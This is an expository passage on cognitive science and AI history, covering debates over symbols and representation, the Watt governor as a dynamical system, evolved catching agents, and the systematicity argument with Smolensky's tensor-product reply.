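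Clancey predicted that programs with categories chosen by a designer would always be limited by them. His example was AARON, which the artist Harold Cohen had rewritten four times in a decade. It could draw people and trees in endless variations but never a crocodile. Today's image generators can draw a crocodile on request because they learned from huge numbers of captioned pictures rather than a designer's list. This supports Clancey's criticism of fixed categories. But he also thought that new categories arise from perceiving and acting together, and the image generators got theirs without acting on anything.

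In *Situativity and Symbols* (1993), the learning researchers James Greeno and Joyce Moore reserved the word "symbol" for something that can be interpreted as standing for something else. By this definition, a road sign that warns of a bend is a symbol for the driver, but the bend itself is not. Whereas Vera and Simon saw situated activity as one kind of symbol processing, Greeno and Moore treated thinking with symbols as a special case of situated activity.

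In a favourite example from this research, somebody needed three-quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. The person measured half a cup, spread it out in a circle and removed a quarter, instead of working out that the answer is three-eighths of a cup. Greeno had argued that teaching should connect formulas more closely with real objects. Vera and Simon agreed that people often fail to use school mathematics in the kitchen, but called this the old problem of transferring what one has learned, which in their view had no bearing on whether the knowledge is symbolic.

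Agre objected that the word "symbolic" had no clear limits. LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations* quotes him as saying that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right". Suchman also replied, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Her position on the canoe is easier to defend than Vera and Simon made it sound, since she had never denied that canoeists plan or that planning helps them.

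Vera and Simon answered Clancey separately from the other three. They kept their broad definition and still held that it was an empirical question whether symbol systems could account for intelligent behaviour.

### The disagreement about symbols

The parties were using at least four definitions of a symbol:

- For Vera and Simon, it is a pattern that designates something for a system. Pengi's marker qualifies.
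- For Agre and Chapman in 1987, symbols in the traditional sense worked through variables that a program ties to particular objects. The marker does not qualify.
- For Clancey, the symbols in dispute are those that the agent itself perceives and interprets. The marker does not qualify.
- For Greeno and Moore, it is something open to interpretation as standing for something else. The marker does not qualify if Pengi merely responds to it.

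Whether Pengi uses symbols therefore depends on what the word "symbol" means. All four groups could agree on how the program works, down to the individual logic gates, and still give different answers.

Vera and Simon's answer also fits poorly with the hypothesis they wanted to protect. In 1976 Newell and Simon had required a symbol system to build and modify expressions in practically unlimited numbers. According to LibreTexts, Andrew Wells objects that Brooks's robots cannot be symbol systems because they lack a general-purpose computer's ability to carry out any computation. The same holds for Pengi, whose gates and markers are fixed. Vera and Simon end their own paper by describing symbol systems as able to construct, store and modify complex structures. Pengi's markers meet the paper's opening definition of a symbol, but the program as a whole does not fit this description. Still, Pengi,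 like Brooks's robots, is too limited to be a counterexample to the hypothesis.

The disagreement was partly about facts. Vera and Simon thought that a canoeist uses remembered strategies while steering between the rocks, while Suchman thought that the canoeist relies mostly on trained skill there. Researchers could test this by comparing equally skilled canoeists who have and have not studied the river, and by changing the course after they have studied it. If the plan matters only at the start, a change halfway down should make little difference.

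Clancey's claim about memory can also be tested. He held that the brain never retrieves a stored structure and always assembles new groups of neurons to produce an action. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues at MIT labelled neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a chamber. When they later used light to activate those neurons in a different chamber, the mice froze. This result is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Clancey's claim, because reactivating some of the same cells was enough to bring back the fear. It does not support Vera and Simon's picture of memory as an "indexed encyclopedia" either, since the experiment gave no evidence that the cells work like an entry that can be looked up and read.

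The parties also made different predictions about engineering. Vera and Simon doubted that systems without planning would ever handle complex tasks. The hybrid robots of the 1990s were evidence for their view, but the Atari networks showed that a machine can get further without planning than they expected, at least when most of the information it needs is on the screen.

### Criticism from inside AI

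In a 1997 essay, "Toward a Critical Technical Practice", Agre wrote about why such arguments were so hard to have. He recalled arriving at MIT with an almost entirely technical education. When he became dissatisfied with AI and turned to philosophy and anthropology, he could not understand the books because he kept trying to translate every sentence into a mechanism he could build. He made progress only when he began to learn these subjects in their own terms.

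Agre's colleagues judged an idea by the program it led to, so a criticism without a program hardly counted as a contribution. The field also used its terms loosely. "Planning" had a precise meaning inside any one program but could cover almost any organised behaviour in conversation, so when Agre described an alternative, they took it for another kind of planning. He wanted researchers to build systems while examining the assumptions behind them, which he called a critical technical practice.

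The 1993 exchange fits his description, with "symbol" in place of "planning". In a 1996 mailing-list message, Agre called Simon brilliant and praised the intellectual integrity of his work with Newell, but said that debating with him in print had been frustrating. Vera and Simon seemed to him to treat every departure from their view of the mind as behaviourism, and from their view of science as relativism. He thought they honestly saw the work that way, as most people in the field would have.

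This is one participant's testimony, and some facts count against the idea that AI shut its critics out. Pengi appeared at the field's main American conference, Xerox employed Suchman while she criticised its machine, and Vera and Simon thanked both her and Agre for comments on drafts of their paper. But Agre complained mainly that people misunderstood the criticism, and the fact that he could publish it does not answer that complaint. Chapman makes a similar complaint on his website, Meaningness, where he quotes the opening of a 2015 survey of research on embodied thinking and remarks that he and Agre had written "a practically identical paper" in 1986.

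## Dynamical systems and the Watt governor

Pengi and Brooks's robots had no planner, but they were still programs that went from one state to the next at each tick of a clock. In the 1990s van Gelder, Beer, Thelen and others proposed giving up these discrete steps too. They held that brain, body and surroundings continuously change one another, and that this should be described with the differential equations physicists use for planets and pendulums. Van Gelder's slogan, in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), was "cognitive agents are dynamical systems". Newell and Simon had called their own hypothesis a "law of qualitative structure" for the study of intelligence, and van Gelder meant the dynamical hypothesis to be a rival law of the same kind.

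### States, parameters and attractors

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. A simple example is a cup of coffee at 80 degrees in a room at 20. Its state is a single number, the temperature *T*, and a differential equation gives the rate at which that number changes:

d*T*/d*t* = −*k*(*T* − *R*)

The left side is the change in degrees per minute, *R* is the temperature of the room, and *k* measures how easily heat escapes. If *k* is 0.05, the coffee loses 3 degrees a minute at first and 1.5 once it has cooled to 50 degrees. *R* and *k* are parameters, quantities that affect the change but stay fixed while it happens. The state space is the set of all possible states, here a line of temperatures. The coffee ends up at 20 degrees wherever on that line it starts, so 20 degrees is an attractor. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle, like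 the swing of a pendulum clock, which returns to its usual rhythm and width after a nudge.

Now suppose the cup is in a small insulated box. The coffee warms the air, and the warmer air slows the cooling of the coffee. *R* is no longer fixed, and it changes according to its own equation, which contains *T*. Two systems are coupled when the state of each affects how the other changes. In *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, Beer (1995) treated an agent and its environment as coupled in this way and attributed the agent's behavior to both together.

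Timing is one reason to prefer differential equations. Hutson (2021) points out in *Representation in Dynamical Systems* that a program fixes the order of its steps but not how long they take. STRIPS would have produced the same plan on a computer ten times slower. The delay doesn't matter much for a puzzle, but someone catching a ball has to move at the right moment. A differential equation gives a rate of change at every moment.

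### Two governors

Van Gelder's main example, in the 1995 paper "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?", was the Watt governor, a part of a steam engine. The engine turned a flywheel that drove the machines in a factory. The flywheel had to keep a nearly constant speed, even though the steam pressure varied and workers connected and disconnected machines. The governor therefore had to keep adjusting the valve that let in the steam.

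Van Gelder first imagined a computational governor, which would repeat these steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they are the same, go back to step 1. Otherwise measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve and go back to step 1.

The device follows Shakey's cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting on a small scale. It needs instruments that turn speed and pressure into numbers, a processor that works on the numbers, and a motor that moves the valve. Van Gelder thought that representation, computation, repeated steps, and separate parts with separate jobs usually occur together.

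The Scottish engineer James Watt had solved the problem in the eighteenth century with a device already used in windmills. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the arms sink and the valve opens. Van Gelder gave this equation for the arms:

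d²*θ*/d*t*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* d*θ*/d*t*

- *θ* is the angle between an arm and the spindle, which is zero when the arm hangs straight down. The left side is the arm's angular acceleration.
- *ω* is the speed of the engine and *n* is the gearing between engine and spindle, so *nω* is the speed of the spindle. This term is the outward push from spinning, which grows with the square of the speed.
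- *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *l* is the length of the arm. This term is the downward pull of gravity.
- *r* measures friction at the hinge, and d*θ*/d*t* is how fast the arm is rising or falling. This term slows the arm in either direction.

The equation contains no desired speed. The designer sets the speed indirectly, by choosing the arms, the gearing and the linkage.

The engine needs an equation too, because the arms affect it through the valve. Marcondes, Comassetto and colleagues (2018), in *Extensive numerical study and circuitry implementation of the Watt governor model*, use a simple one:

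d*ω*/d*t* = (*μ* cos *θ* − *F*) / *I*

*F* is the load from the machines, and *I* is the flywheel's resistance to changes of speed. The turning force from the steam is *μ* cos *θ*, where *μ* is a constant, so the force falls as the arms rise. The engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms, and the arm angle appears in the equation for the engine, so the two equations are coupled.

### When the load rises

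Suppose the arms are 30 centimetres long and the engine is running steadily with the arms at 60 degrees. Nothing is changing, so both right-hand sides are zero. This gives cos *θ* = *F*/*μ* and (*nω*)² = *g*/(*l* cos *θ*). The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so the spindle makes about 77 turns a minute.

Workers then connect another machine, which raises the load by 10%. The arms have not yet moved, so the engine gets the same steam as before and slows down under the extra load. The outward push on the arms weakens, gravity pulls them down, and the valve opens further. The arms may sink too far and rise again, but friction makes each swing smaller than the last. They settle where cos *θ* is 0.55, at about 57 degrees, and the spindle makes about 74 turns a minute. The engine has lost less than 5% of its speed. If the valve had been stuck, the engine in this model would have kept slowing until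 it stopped.

Watt's governor brings the engine only part of the way back to 77 turns. The computational governor could bring it all the way back, because it stores the desired speed and keeps adjusting the valve until the engine reaches it.

The new steady state is an attractor only if there is enough friction at the hinge. With too little, the arms overshoot every time and the speed keeps rising and falling. In these equations, a load 10% heavier needs about 15% more friction, so one extra machine could make a steady engine start to oscillate. This is called a bifurcation, a change in which a small difference in a parameter creates or destroys an attractor. Marcondes and colleagues found it in their simulations, along with settings at which the motion became chaotic. A computational governor can also oscillate if it reacts too strongly or too late, and a list of its steps would not reveal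 this, which is a good reason to study control with differential equations, whatever one thinks about representation.

### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

Van Gelder gave four arguments against most people's first intuition, which he called misleading, that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine. In 1998 the philosopher William Bechtel answered all four in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. Both accepted, following Haugeland, that a representation stands in for something else and so enables a system to respond appropriately to that thing. Bechtel added that something must use the representation. He argued that in the governor, the arm angle stands in for the speed of the flywheel, and the valve mechanism uses it.

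Van Gelder argued mainly that ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the concept of representation adds nothing. Bechtel replied that an explanation can rely on the concept without using the word. A flywheel's speed cannot open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the valve mechanism could use. Anyone explaining the governor to a beginner would start with how the arms respond to the speed.

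Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for the angle to represent the speed. Bechtel agreed, but answered that the angle does represent the speed because the valve uses it. The noise of the engine also rises with its speed, but it represents nothing for the governor because no part of the governor uses it.

Van Gelder then denied that angle and speed are properly correlated, because the arms lag behind changes in speed. Just after the load rises, the engine may have slowed to 75 turns while the arms are still near 60 degrees, the angle that corresponds to 77 turns. Bechtel called this a brief misrepresentation and saw no problem with it, since representations can be wrong. He cited the philosopher Ruth Millikan, on whose view a detector built to warn of radiation leaks would represent leaks even if it only ever gave false alarms.

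Van Gelder considered his deepest argument to be that the governor's arm angle and the engine's speed are "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior", a relationship he thought too subtle for the notion of representation. Bechtel replied that one thing can stand in for another while the two are coupled. A car's speedometer supports his point. The needle represents the car's speed throughout, even when the driver sees it and slows down, making it fall.

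Hutson, who sides with Bechtel, suggests that people hesitate to call the arm angle a representation because the arms physically push the valve, whereas a representation is supposed to work through the information it carries. But an engineer could replace the linkage with an electronic sensor that measures the arm angle and a motor that turns the valve. The angle would then play the same role in controlling the valve without the arms pushing it.

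Bechtel has the stronger argument under the definition of representation that he and van Gelder share, but it gives little help to defenders of GOFAI. He describes the arm angle as a very low-level representation and accepts that many tasks may need nothing higher. The governor cannot combine the angle with other representations or use it when the engine is absent, and nothing in the device corresponds to the calculations in step 3. The governor is therefore a poor example of control without representation, though it is a good example of control without computation, which was the question in van Gelder's title.

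Van Gelder did not need the stronger claim. In a passage Bechtel quotes, he and the cognitive scientist Robert Port allowed that the states and attractors of a dynamical system can be representations. The difference, they wrote, is that a computational system's rules apply to its representations, whereas a dynamical system's rules apply to numerical states. Shakey's rule for pushing, for instance, contains statements such as AT(BOX2, c), while the equation for the governor's arms contains only quantities.

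It is easy to read representations into a machine like this. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) described the governor using active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways of reducing prediction errors. In their equations, the governor has a model of the steam engine and acts to make its predictions come true. They concluded that this model is an observer's description, not something inside the governor, and that a theory which fits almost any system may explain little about minds. Their warning applies less to Bechtel, because his test requires a part that uses the representation.

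### An agent that catches falling objects

A governor performs only one task, and nobody thinks it has a mind. Beer looked for what he called minimally cognitive behaviour, the simplest behaviour that raises interesting questions about cognition. John Gallagher and Beer's 1999 *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents* described simulated agents that walk sideways to catch falling objects.

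The agent has one leg and moves along a line at the bottom of a square world 500 units wide, while objects 10 units wide fall from above. A fan of 15 sensors points upwards, and each responds more strongly the closer an object is. The sensors feed a network of 22 simulated neurons, three of which control the leg and foot. Each neuron obeys this equation:

*τᵢ* d*yᵢ*/d*t* = −*yᵢ* + Σⱼ *wⱼᵢ* σ(*yⱼ* + *bⱼ*) + *sIᵢ*

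*yᵢ* is the state of neuron *i*, and *τᵢ* sets how quickly it changes. The sum adds up the outputs of the neurons connected to neuron *i*, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, *wⱼᵢ*. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, *bⱼ* shifts the point at which neuron *j* becomes active, and *sIᵢ* is the input from a sensor. With steady input, a neuron approaches a resting value much as the coffee approaches room temperature.

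Gallagher and Beer used a genetic algorithm to set the network's 94 parameters. It started with 100 random networks, kept more copies of the better ones, changed some of their parameters at random, and repeated this for 143 generations. To score a network, the program dropped objects at six distances from the agent, between 10 and 110 units, and averaged the squared distances by which the agent missed. An agent that never moved would have scored about 4,770. The best three networks scored 1.4, 1.65 and 12.73. In 2,000 further trials with random positions, they typically missed by about 3 to 6 units, so they had not just learned the six test cases.

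When no object is in view, the best agent stands with its foot raised and its leg swinging. The motor neurons have two attractors, one for each direction of swing, and feedback from the leg's angle sensors keeps switching them from one to the other, so the leg never comes to rest. An interneuron on each side helps keep the foot up. When an object reaches the outermost sensor on the left, that sensor shuts off the left interneuron and the foot comes down. The interneuron's activity rises and falls with the swing of the leg, so the sensor can shut it off only while the leg is swinging left, which ensures that the agent steps in the correct direction. The foot neuron then turns the interneuron back on, which lifts the foot for another step. Once the object is overhead, the central sensor inhibits the motor neurons, changing the rhythm so that the foot stays up while the agent waits for the object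 to land.

This also explains why the agent sometimes stops halfway and stands swinging its leg until an object comes back into view. After evolution, only five of its 15 sensors affect its behaviour, so the object can fall into a gap between them.

The network never calculates how far away the object is or how many steps to take. Each step changes what the sensors detect, and the number of steps depends on this feedback. But the explanation does not show that the agent lacks representations. By Bechtel's test, the signal from the left sensor represents an object on the left, because the rest of the network uses that signal to step left.

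Gallagher and Beer reached their explanation by removing neurons and tracing how the remaining ones affected each other. Dynamicists had often contrasted their approach with explaining a system by its parts. Bechtel had replied that even the governor has three parts that work on different principles: the engine, the spinning arms and the valve linkage. Zednik (2011) likewise argues that some dynamical explanations, including one of Beer's, describe mechanisms, and that researchers might look for representations in those mechanisms.

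### Representation-hungry problems

In "Doing without Representing?" (1994), Clark and Toribio objected that examples like the governor were too easy. They thought two kinds of problem were "representation-hungry":

- Problems about things that are absent, imaginary or in the future. Someone planning a holiday has to respond to a beach that is nowhere near.
- Problems about abstract features. Someone asked to pick out the valuable things in a room has to treat a painting, a ring and a signed letter alike, though they have no obvious physical property in common.

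The governor has neither problem, because the engine's speed is always present and moves the arms by physical force. It would have an abstract problem if it had to slow the engine for anything dangerous, whether a frayed belt, a smell of burning or a child near the flywheel. Kirsh had argued that Brooks's robots had similar limits.

Dynamicists responded by building agents for such tasks. Gallagher and Beer changed the catching task so that the agent went permanently blind as soon as it began to move. It had to watch the object first, then travel to the right place from memory. The agents in this version slid along the line instead of walking. Two of three evolutionary runs produced a fairly good agent. In random trials, these two agents typically missed by about 12 and 15 units, several times the error of the best walking agents. One had apparently memorised a few fixed destinations and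 could not aim between them, while the other was reasonably accurate over most of the range.

This experiment shows that a small network of continuously changing neurons can act on something it no longer senses, but not that it does so without representation. Once the agent is moving, nothing from outside reaches the network, so how far the agent goes must depend on the state of the neurons when it lost its sight. That state carries information about where the object was, and the agent uses that information to get there. Gallagher and Beer themselves asked whether one neuron or a group of them represented the location, and left the question open.

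According to Hutson, Beer accepted that any agent that is more than purely reactive needs internal states, but not that every internal state is a representation. Hutson considers this close to a dispute about words. That assessment is fair for the blind agents, since both sides could agree on every detail of the network.

In *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami later measured representation as the information a network's internal states carry about its surroundings beyond what its sensors currently supply. They evolved agents to tell falling blocks apart, a task like Beer's, and found that this quantity rose as the agents improved. The result suggests that evolution tends to produce representations when they help with a task, at least if stored information of this kind counts as representation.

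In 2001, Thelen, Gregor Schöner and colleagues modelled an error that real babies make when reaching for hidden toys. A baby who has several times found a toy at place A watches somebody hide it at place B, and a few seconds later reaches for A. Psychologists had explained this by saying that babies lack a proper concept of an object. In Thelen's model, seeing the toy hidden at B creates a tendency to reach there, but this soon fades, while the memory of earlier reaches continues to favour A. The error depends on the delay in the model, as it does in real babies. The model accounts for reaching towards a hidden toy without giving the baby a belief about where the toy is, but it does include a memory of past reaches.

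Dynamicists have had more trouble with abstract features. Hutson's example is the work of Freeman, whom Dreyfus had also admired. Freeman and Christine Skarda recorded activity in rabbits' olfactory bulbs, the part of the brain that first receives signals about smells. In their account, the activity is chaotic until the rabbit sniffs, and then settles into a different repeating pattern for each familiar smell. Hutson says that each pattern represents a smell. This fits Dreyfus's reading of Freeman, since a pattern can stand for a smell without describing it. But recognising a smell is still far from recognising an abstract feature, such as whether something is valuable.

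In 2003 Beer published a detailed analysis of an agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. The agent scans each object by moving back and forth beneath it, then stays under it or moves away. Beer wrote that the agent's network does not by itself "know" the difference between the shapes, because the distinction arises only when the network interacts with its body and surroundings. Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, praised the analysis but asked about agents that do know the difference and still act wrongly. For example, a child playing the same game might move towards a diamond and at once realise the mistake, and people who understand a sign telling them not to flush a faulty toilet sometimes flush it anyway.

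In such cases a person's judgement differs from their action, but in Beer's agent the only evidence of a judgement is the movement itself. Clark thought explaining the difference might require representations of goals. He admitted that he might seem to be moving the goalposts, and he was, since the 1994 objection did not involve noticing one's own errors. The new demand is still reasonable for a theory of human thinking, and an agent that uses a single network for both judging and acting does not meet it.

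The strongest later evidence comes from neuroscience. In 2013 Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues studied monkeys that watched moving coloured dots and reported either the main direction or the main colour, depending on a cue. The researchers trained a recurrent neural network, one whose neurons feed back into each other, on the same task, and its activity resembled the monkeys' neural activity. The network contained a line attractor, a row of neighbouring resting states. Evidence about the cued feature pushed the network along this line, while evidence about the other feature had almost no lasting effect. The network's position on the line preserved the result after the dots disappeared. The network therefore retained information about something no longer visible and used the same dots differently in different contexts. These are modest versions of Clark and Toribio's two problems.

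Neuroscientists call this approach "computation through dynamics". *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* (2023) describes how they model a population of neurons with the equation d**x**/d*t* = *f*(**x**(*t*), **u**(*t*)), in which **x** is the state of the neurons and **u** is the external input. Van Gelder used the same kind of mathematics, but these researchers regard the changing state as the way the brain computes, not as an alternative to computation.

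## What makes an internal state a representation

The disagreement about the governor's arms resembled earlier ones about Allen's sonar map and Pengi's markers. People who agreed on how a machine worked still disagreed about whether anything in it was a representation. Kirsh called the concept "a sore spot in foundational studies of mind", because nobody could say exactly what it takes for a state to represent something. Much of the trouble came from people using one word for different requirements. Four requirements recur in the dispute:

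- Covariation: the state varies with something in the world.
- Use: the system uses the state because it varies with that thing.
- Absence: the state can guide behaviour when the thing is beyond the reach of the senses.
- Combination: the system can combine the state with others according to rules, and the meaning of the result depends on its parts.

### The four requirements

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures covariation by mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

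*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *Y*. Suppose a door is open half the time, which gives one bit of uncertainty. A sensor that is always right carries one bit of information about the door. A sensor that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits, and one that is right half the time carries none.

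Kirsh remarked that if covariation is enough for representation, then Brooks accepted representations too, because the messages in his robots' wires vary with edges and other things around them. But covariation is too broad a criterion. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the speed of a steam engine carries exactly as much information about the governor's arms as the arms carry about the speed, yet nobody thinks the flywheel represents the arms. The philosopher William Ramsey, whom Yetman quotes, complained that machine-learning researchers apply the word "representation" to almost anything that comes between a network's input and its output.

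Bechtel's account of the governor added the requirement that a representation be used, and Newell and Simon's definition of designation includes a similar requirement. Yetman divides use into several conditions. The system must be able to exploit the information, exploiting it must enable behaviour that still works when circumstances change slightly, and the state must help cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when somebody navigates by it, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the traveller does depends on that information.

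Most philosophers add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Jacqueline Harding's 2023 criteria for language models include this condition, but Yetman leaves it out. Yetman's example is a map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain success, but the map still misrepresents the side streets, so the example doesn't remove the need for possible error. The way a representation is used helps to explain what error is. Anderson (2003) argues in *Representations, symbols, and embodiment* that a representation is something that guides action towards a thing, and that its errors show up when the action fails.

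Kirsh came closest to the absence requirement when he wrote about actions that have to suit things "distant in time and space". A creature that relies on perception can prepare for the future only if there is evidence of it in the present. Clark and Toribio's first kind of representation-hungry problem also involves such cases. None of the three defined representation this way, but they thought these cases were hard to handle without representations.

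For the combination requirement, Kirsh defined a symbolic representation as "one which can be combined and manipulated". Its notation must have separable elements that can form larger expressions, and the meaning of an expression must depend only on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. Kirsh took the rule about meaning from the logician Gottlob Frege. For example, Shakey could use the elements AT, BOX1, BOX2, b and c to form four statements about where two boxes are, and the meaning of each follows from its elements. Kirsh thought this was the kind of representation Brooks really opposed.

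These requirements are only roughly in order of strength, because a program's states could meet the combination requirement without meeting the absence requirement. For example, the program could build a full sentence about whatever its camera shows and erase it as soon as the picture changes.

### Applying them to the machines

The table applies the requirements to the main examples, along with Gallagher and Beer's agents that went blind before moving.

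| State | Covariation | Use | Absence | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey's statement AT(BOX1, b) | Yes, while the model is up to date | Yes, for planning | Yes, the box can be in another room | Yes |
| Allen's sonar map | Yes | Yes, for steering | No, a new map replaces it every second | No |
| Pengi's marker on a bee | Yes | Yes, for choosing moves | No, the bee is on the screen | No, fixed gates only compare markers |
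| The governor's arm angle | Yes, with a short lag | Yes, for setting the valve | No | No |
| The blind agents' neurons | Yes | Yes, for reaching the object | Yes | No |

Allen's modules combine the pushes from several obstacles only by adding them into a single force. The robot can't recover the obstacles from that force or use it to work out what would happen if one of them moved. Allen's stored destination works better than the map as a stand-in for something absent, because it keeps guiding the robot during a detour.

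Every state in the table meets the requirement of use, but only Shakey's statement also meets the requirement of combination. Bechtel required only use when he found representations in the governor, and Vera and Simon in effect did the same when they called Pengi's markers symbols. Van Gelder, Brooks, and Agre and Chapman were right about their examples to the extent that they were denying that those examples met the requirement of combination.

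Anderson wrote that it is misleading to suggest "that every representation is a symbol" or that every system with representations is a physical symbol system. This mistake kept these disputes going. Vera and Simon had made it when defending the physical symbol system hypothesis, and Anderson admitted that he too had used "representation" and "symbol" inconsistently.

The requirement leaves open how much of human intelligence depends on combination. Kirsh addressed that question in his arguments from advice and planning, as did Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn in an argument against connectionism.

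### What researchers mean by the word

Neuroscience has no widely accepted view of what makes neural activity a representation either, as Vilarroya (2017) noted in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how researchers apply the concept. Of the 736 people who completed their survey, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

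The participants read about four imaginary experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures. They then rated six descriptions of this response on a seven-point scale. Three of the descriptions were that the activity represented the stimulus, was about it or identified it. The others were that it carried information about the stimulus, processed it or responded to it. Favela and Machery varied the experiments in ways that bear on the requirements above:

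- The response came from a single neuron or from a whole brain area.
- The area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses.
- Participants learned only that the area's activity was correlated with faces, or also that the area belonged to a wider network for recognising them.
- An area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house.

A large majority in every discipline said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists considered a particular piece of brain activity, on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented the stimulus. Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two camps. They were much more willing to say that the activity responded to the stimulus or processed it.

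It made little difference whether the response came from one neuron or a whole area. Psychologists were more willing to speak of representation when the area responded only to faces, but among neuroscientists this effect was too small to be significant. Learning that the area belonged to a wider network had no detectable effect on whether participants called its activity a representation, although Bechtel and Yetman consider use central to representation. Neuroscientists and psychologists were also unwilling to say that the area had misrepresented the house.

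Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation may be too imprecise to settle some debates, and suggested reforming or abandoning it. In *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, they also discuss accepting the imprecision, because a vague concept can be easier to use across disciplines. In a commentary with the same title as their study, Richmond (2023) objected that a concept can be useful in science without sorting things into two classes. For example, researchers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids without believing that traffic is a fluid.

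The descriptions also left out whether the activity continued after the face had gone and whether the brain could combine it with anything else, which some researchers would consider important. Someone with a precise but demanding concept of representation could therefore reasonably have chosen the middle of the scale. So the survey is better evidence that scientists lack a shared standard than that their individual standards are vague.

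### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued in 1988 that human thought needs representations with parts. They didn't accuse connectionists of rejecting representation, since connectionists routinely say what the units in their networks stand for. Their own example was about John and "the girl", but with Mary in her place the argument goes like this:

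1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. To think a thought is to be in a state that represents what one is thinking.
3. The ability to be in one of these states therefore comes with the ability to be in the other, and a theory of the mind has to explain why.
4. The best explanation is that both states have the same parts, JOHN, LOVES and MARY, in different arrangements, and that each part means the same in both.
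5. Connectionist representations don't have such parts, and the processes in a connectionist network don't respond to such structure.
6. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network at the level at which it represents the world.

The conclusion leaves connectionism a role as a theory of the brain's hardware, but not as a rival theory of thought.

Systematicity is Fodor and Pylyshyn's name for the property described in the first premise. They contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without being able to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this, although they can have gaps in vocabulary, such as knowing the word "cat" but not "deciduous conifer".

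They also thought that animals are systematic, since it would be strange if an animal could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but never one of a triangle larger than a square. Dennett was less sure. He argued that an animal may think that a lion wants to eat it, but that this gives no reason to suppose the animal can think that it wants to eat the lion. The premise that thought is systematic is much safer for people than for animals.

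An older argument assumed that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Rumelhart and his colleague James McClelland denied that this ability is essential to human thought, and pointed out that people struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow the rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. But they preferred to argue from systematicity because that argument doesn't assume unlimited abilities.

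The fifth premise fits some networks well. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a scheme by Hinton in which a unit represents a person together with a role. Active units for "John as lover" and "Mary as loved" could represent that John loves Mary. The thought that Mary loves John needs two other units, "Mary as lover" and "John as loved". A network could have the first pair without the second, so the scheme doesn't explain why people who can think one thought can think the other.

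The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa and others pointed out a weakness in the fourth premise, which is that having symbols doesn't guarantee systematicity. A programmer could write a rule that accepts JOHN only before LOVES and MARY only after it, and the program could then represent JOHN LOVES MARY but not MARY LOVES JOHN. Symbols with parts make systematicity easy to achieve, but a classical theory still needs to explain why the mind has rules that allow both arrangements.

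### Smolensky's reply

Connectionists mostly attacked the fifth premise. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out that many researchers had already tried to build structured representations in neural networks. The most developed proposal came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked representations spread across many units.

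In his first example, Smolensky took the pattern of activity that represents a cup with coffee and subtracted the pattern for an empty cup. The remainder represents coffee in a cup, with features such as a brown liquid touching porcelain. The same subtraction for a can of coffee would leave a different pattern. The representation has parts, but the part for coffee varies with its context, contrary to the fourth premise. Smolensky thought that symbols and rules describe such a network only approximately.

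In 1990 he published a more general method for building structures out of patterns, the tensor product. A small version shows how it works. Let John be the pair of numbers (1, 1) and Mary the pair (1, −1). The roles also need pairs, so let the lover be (1, 1) and the loved be (1, −1). To put a person in a role, multiply each number in the person's pair by each number in the role's pair. This gives four numbers for each person in a role, and adding two such sets gives the whole thought:

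| Thought | Lover | Loved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | John: 1, 1, 1, 1 | Mary: 1, −1, −1, 1 | 2, 0, 0, 2 |
| Mary loves John | Mary: 1, 1, −1, −1 | John: 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2, 0, 0, −2 |

The network can recover the lover by averaging the first two numbers of the sum and then the last two. For 2, 0, 0, 2 this gives (1, 1), which is John, and for 2, 0, 0, −2 it gives (1, −1), which is Mary. No single unit stands for John. But a network that builds representations this way can represent Mary loving John if it can represent John loving Mary, because it uses the same four pairs for both.

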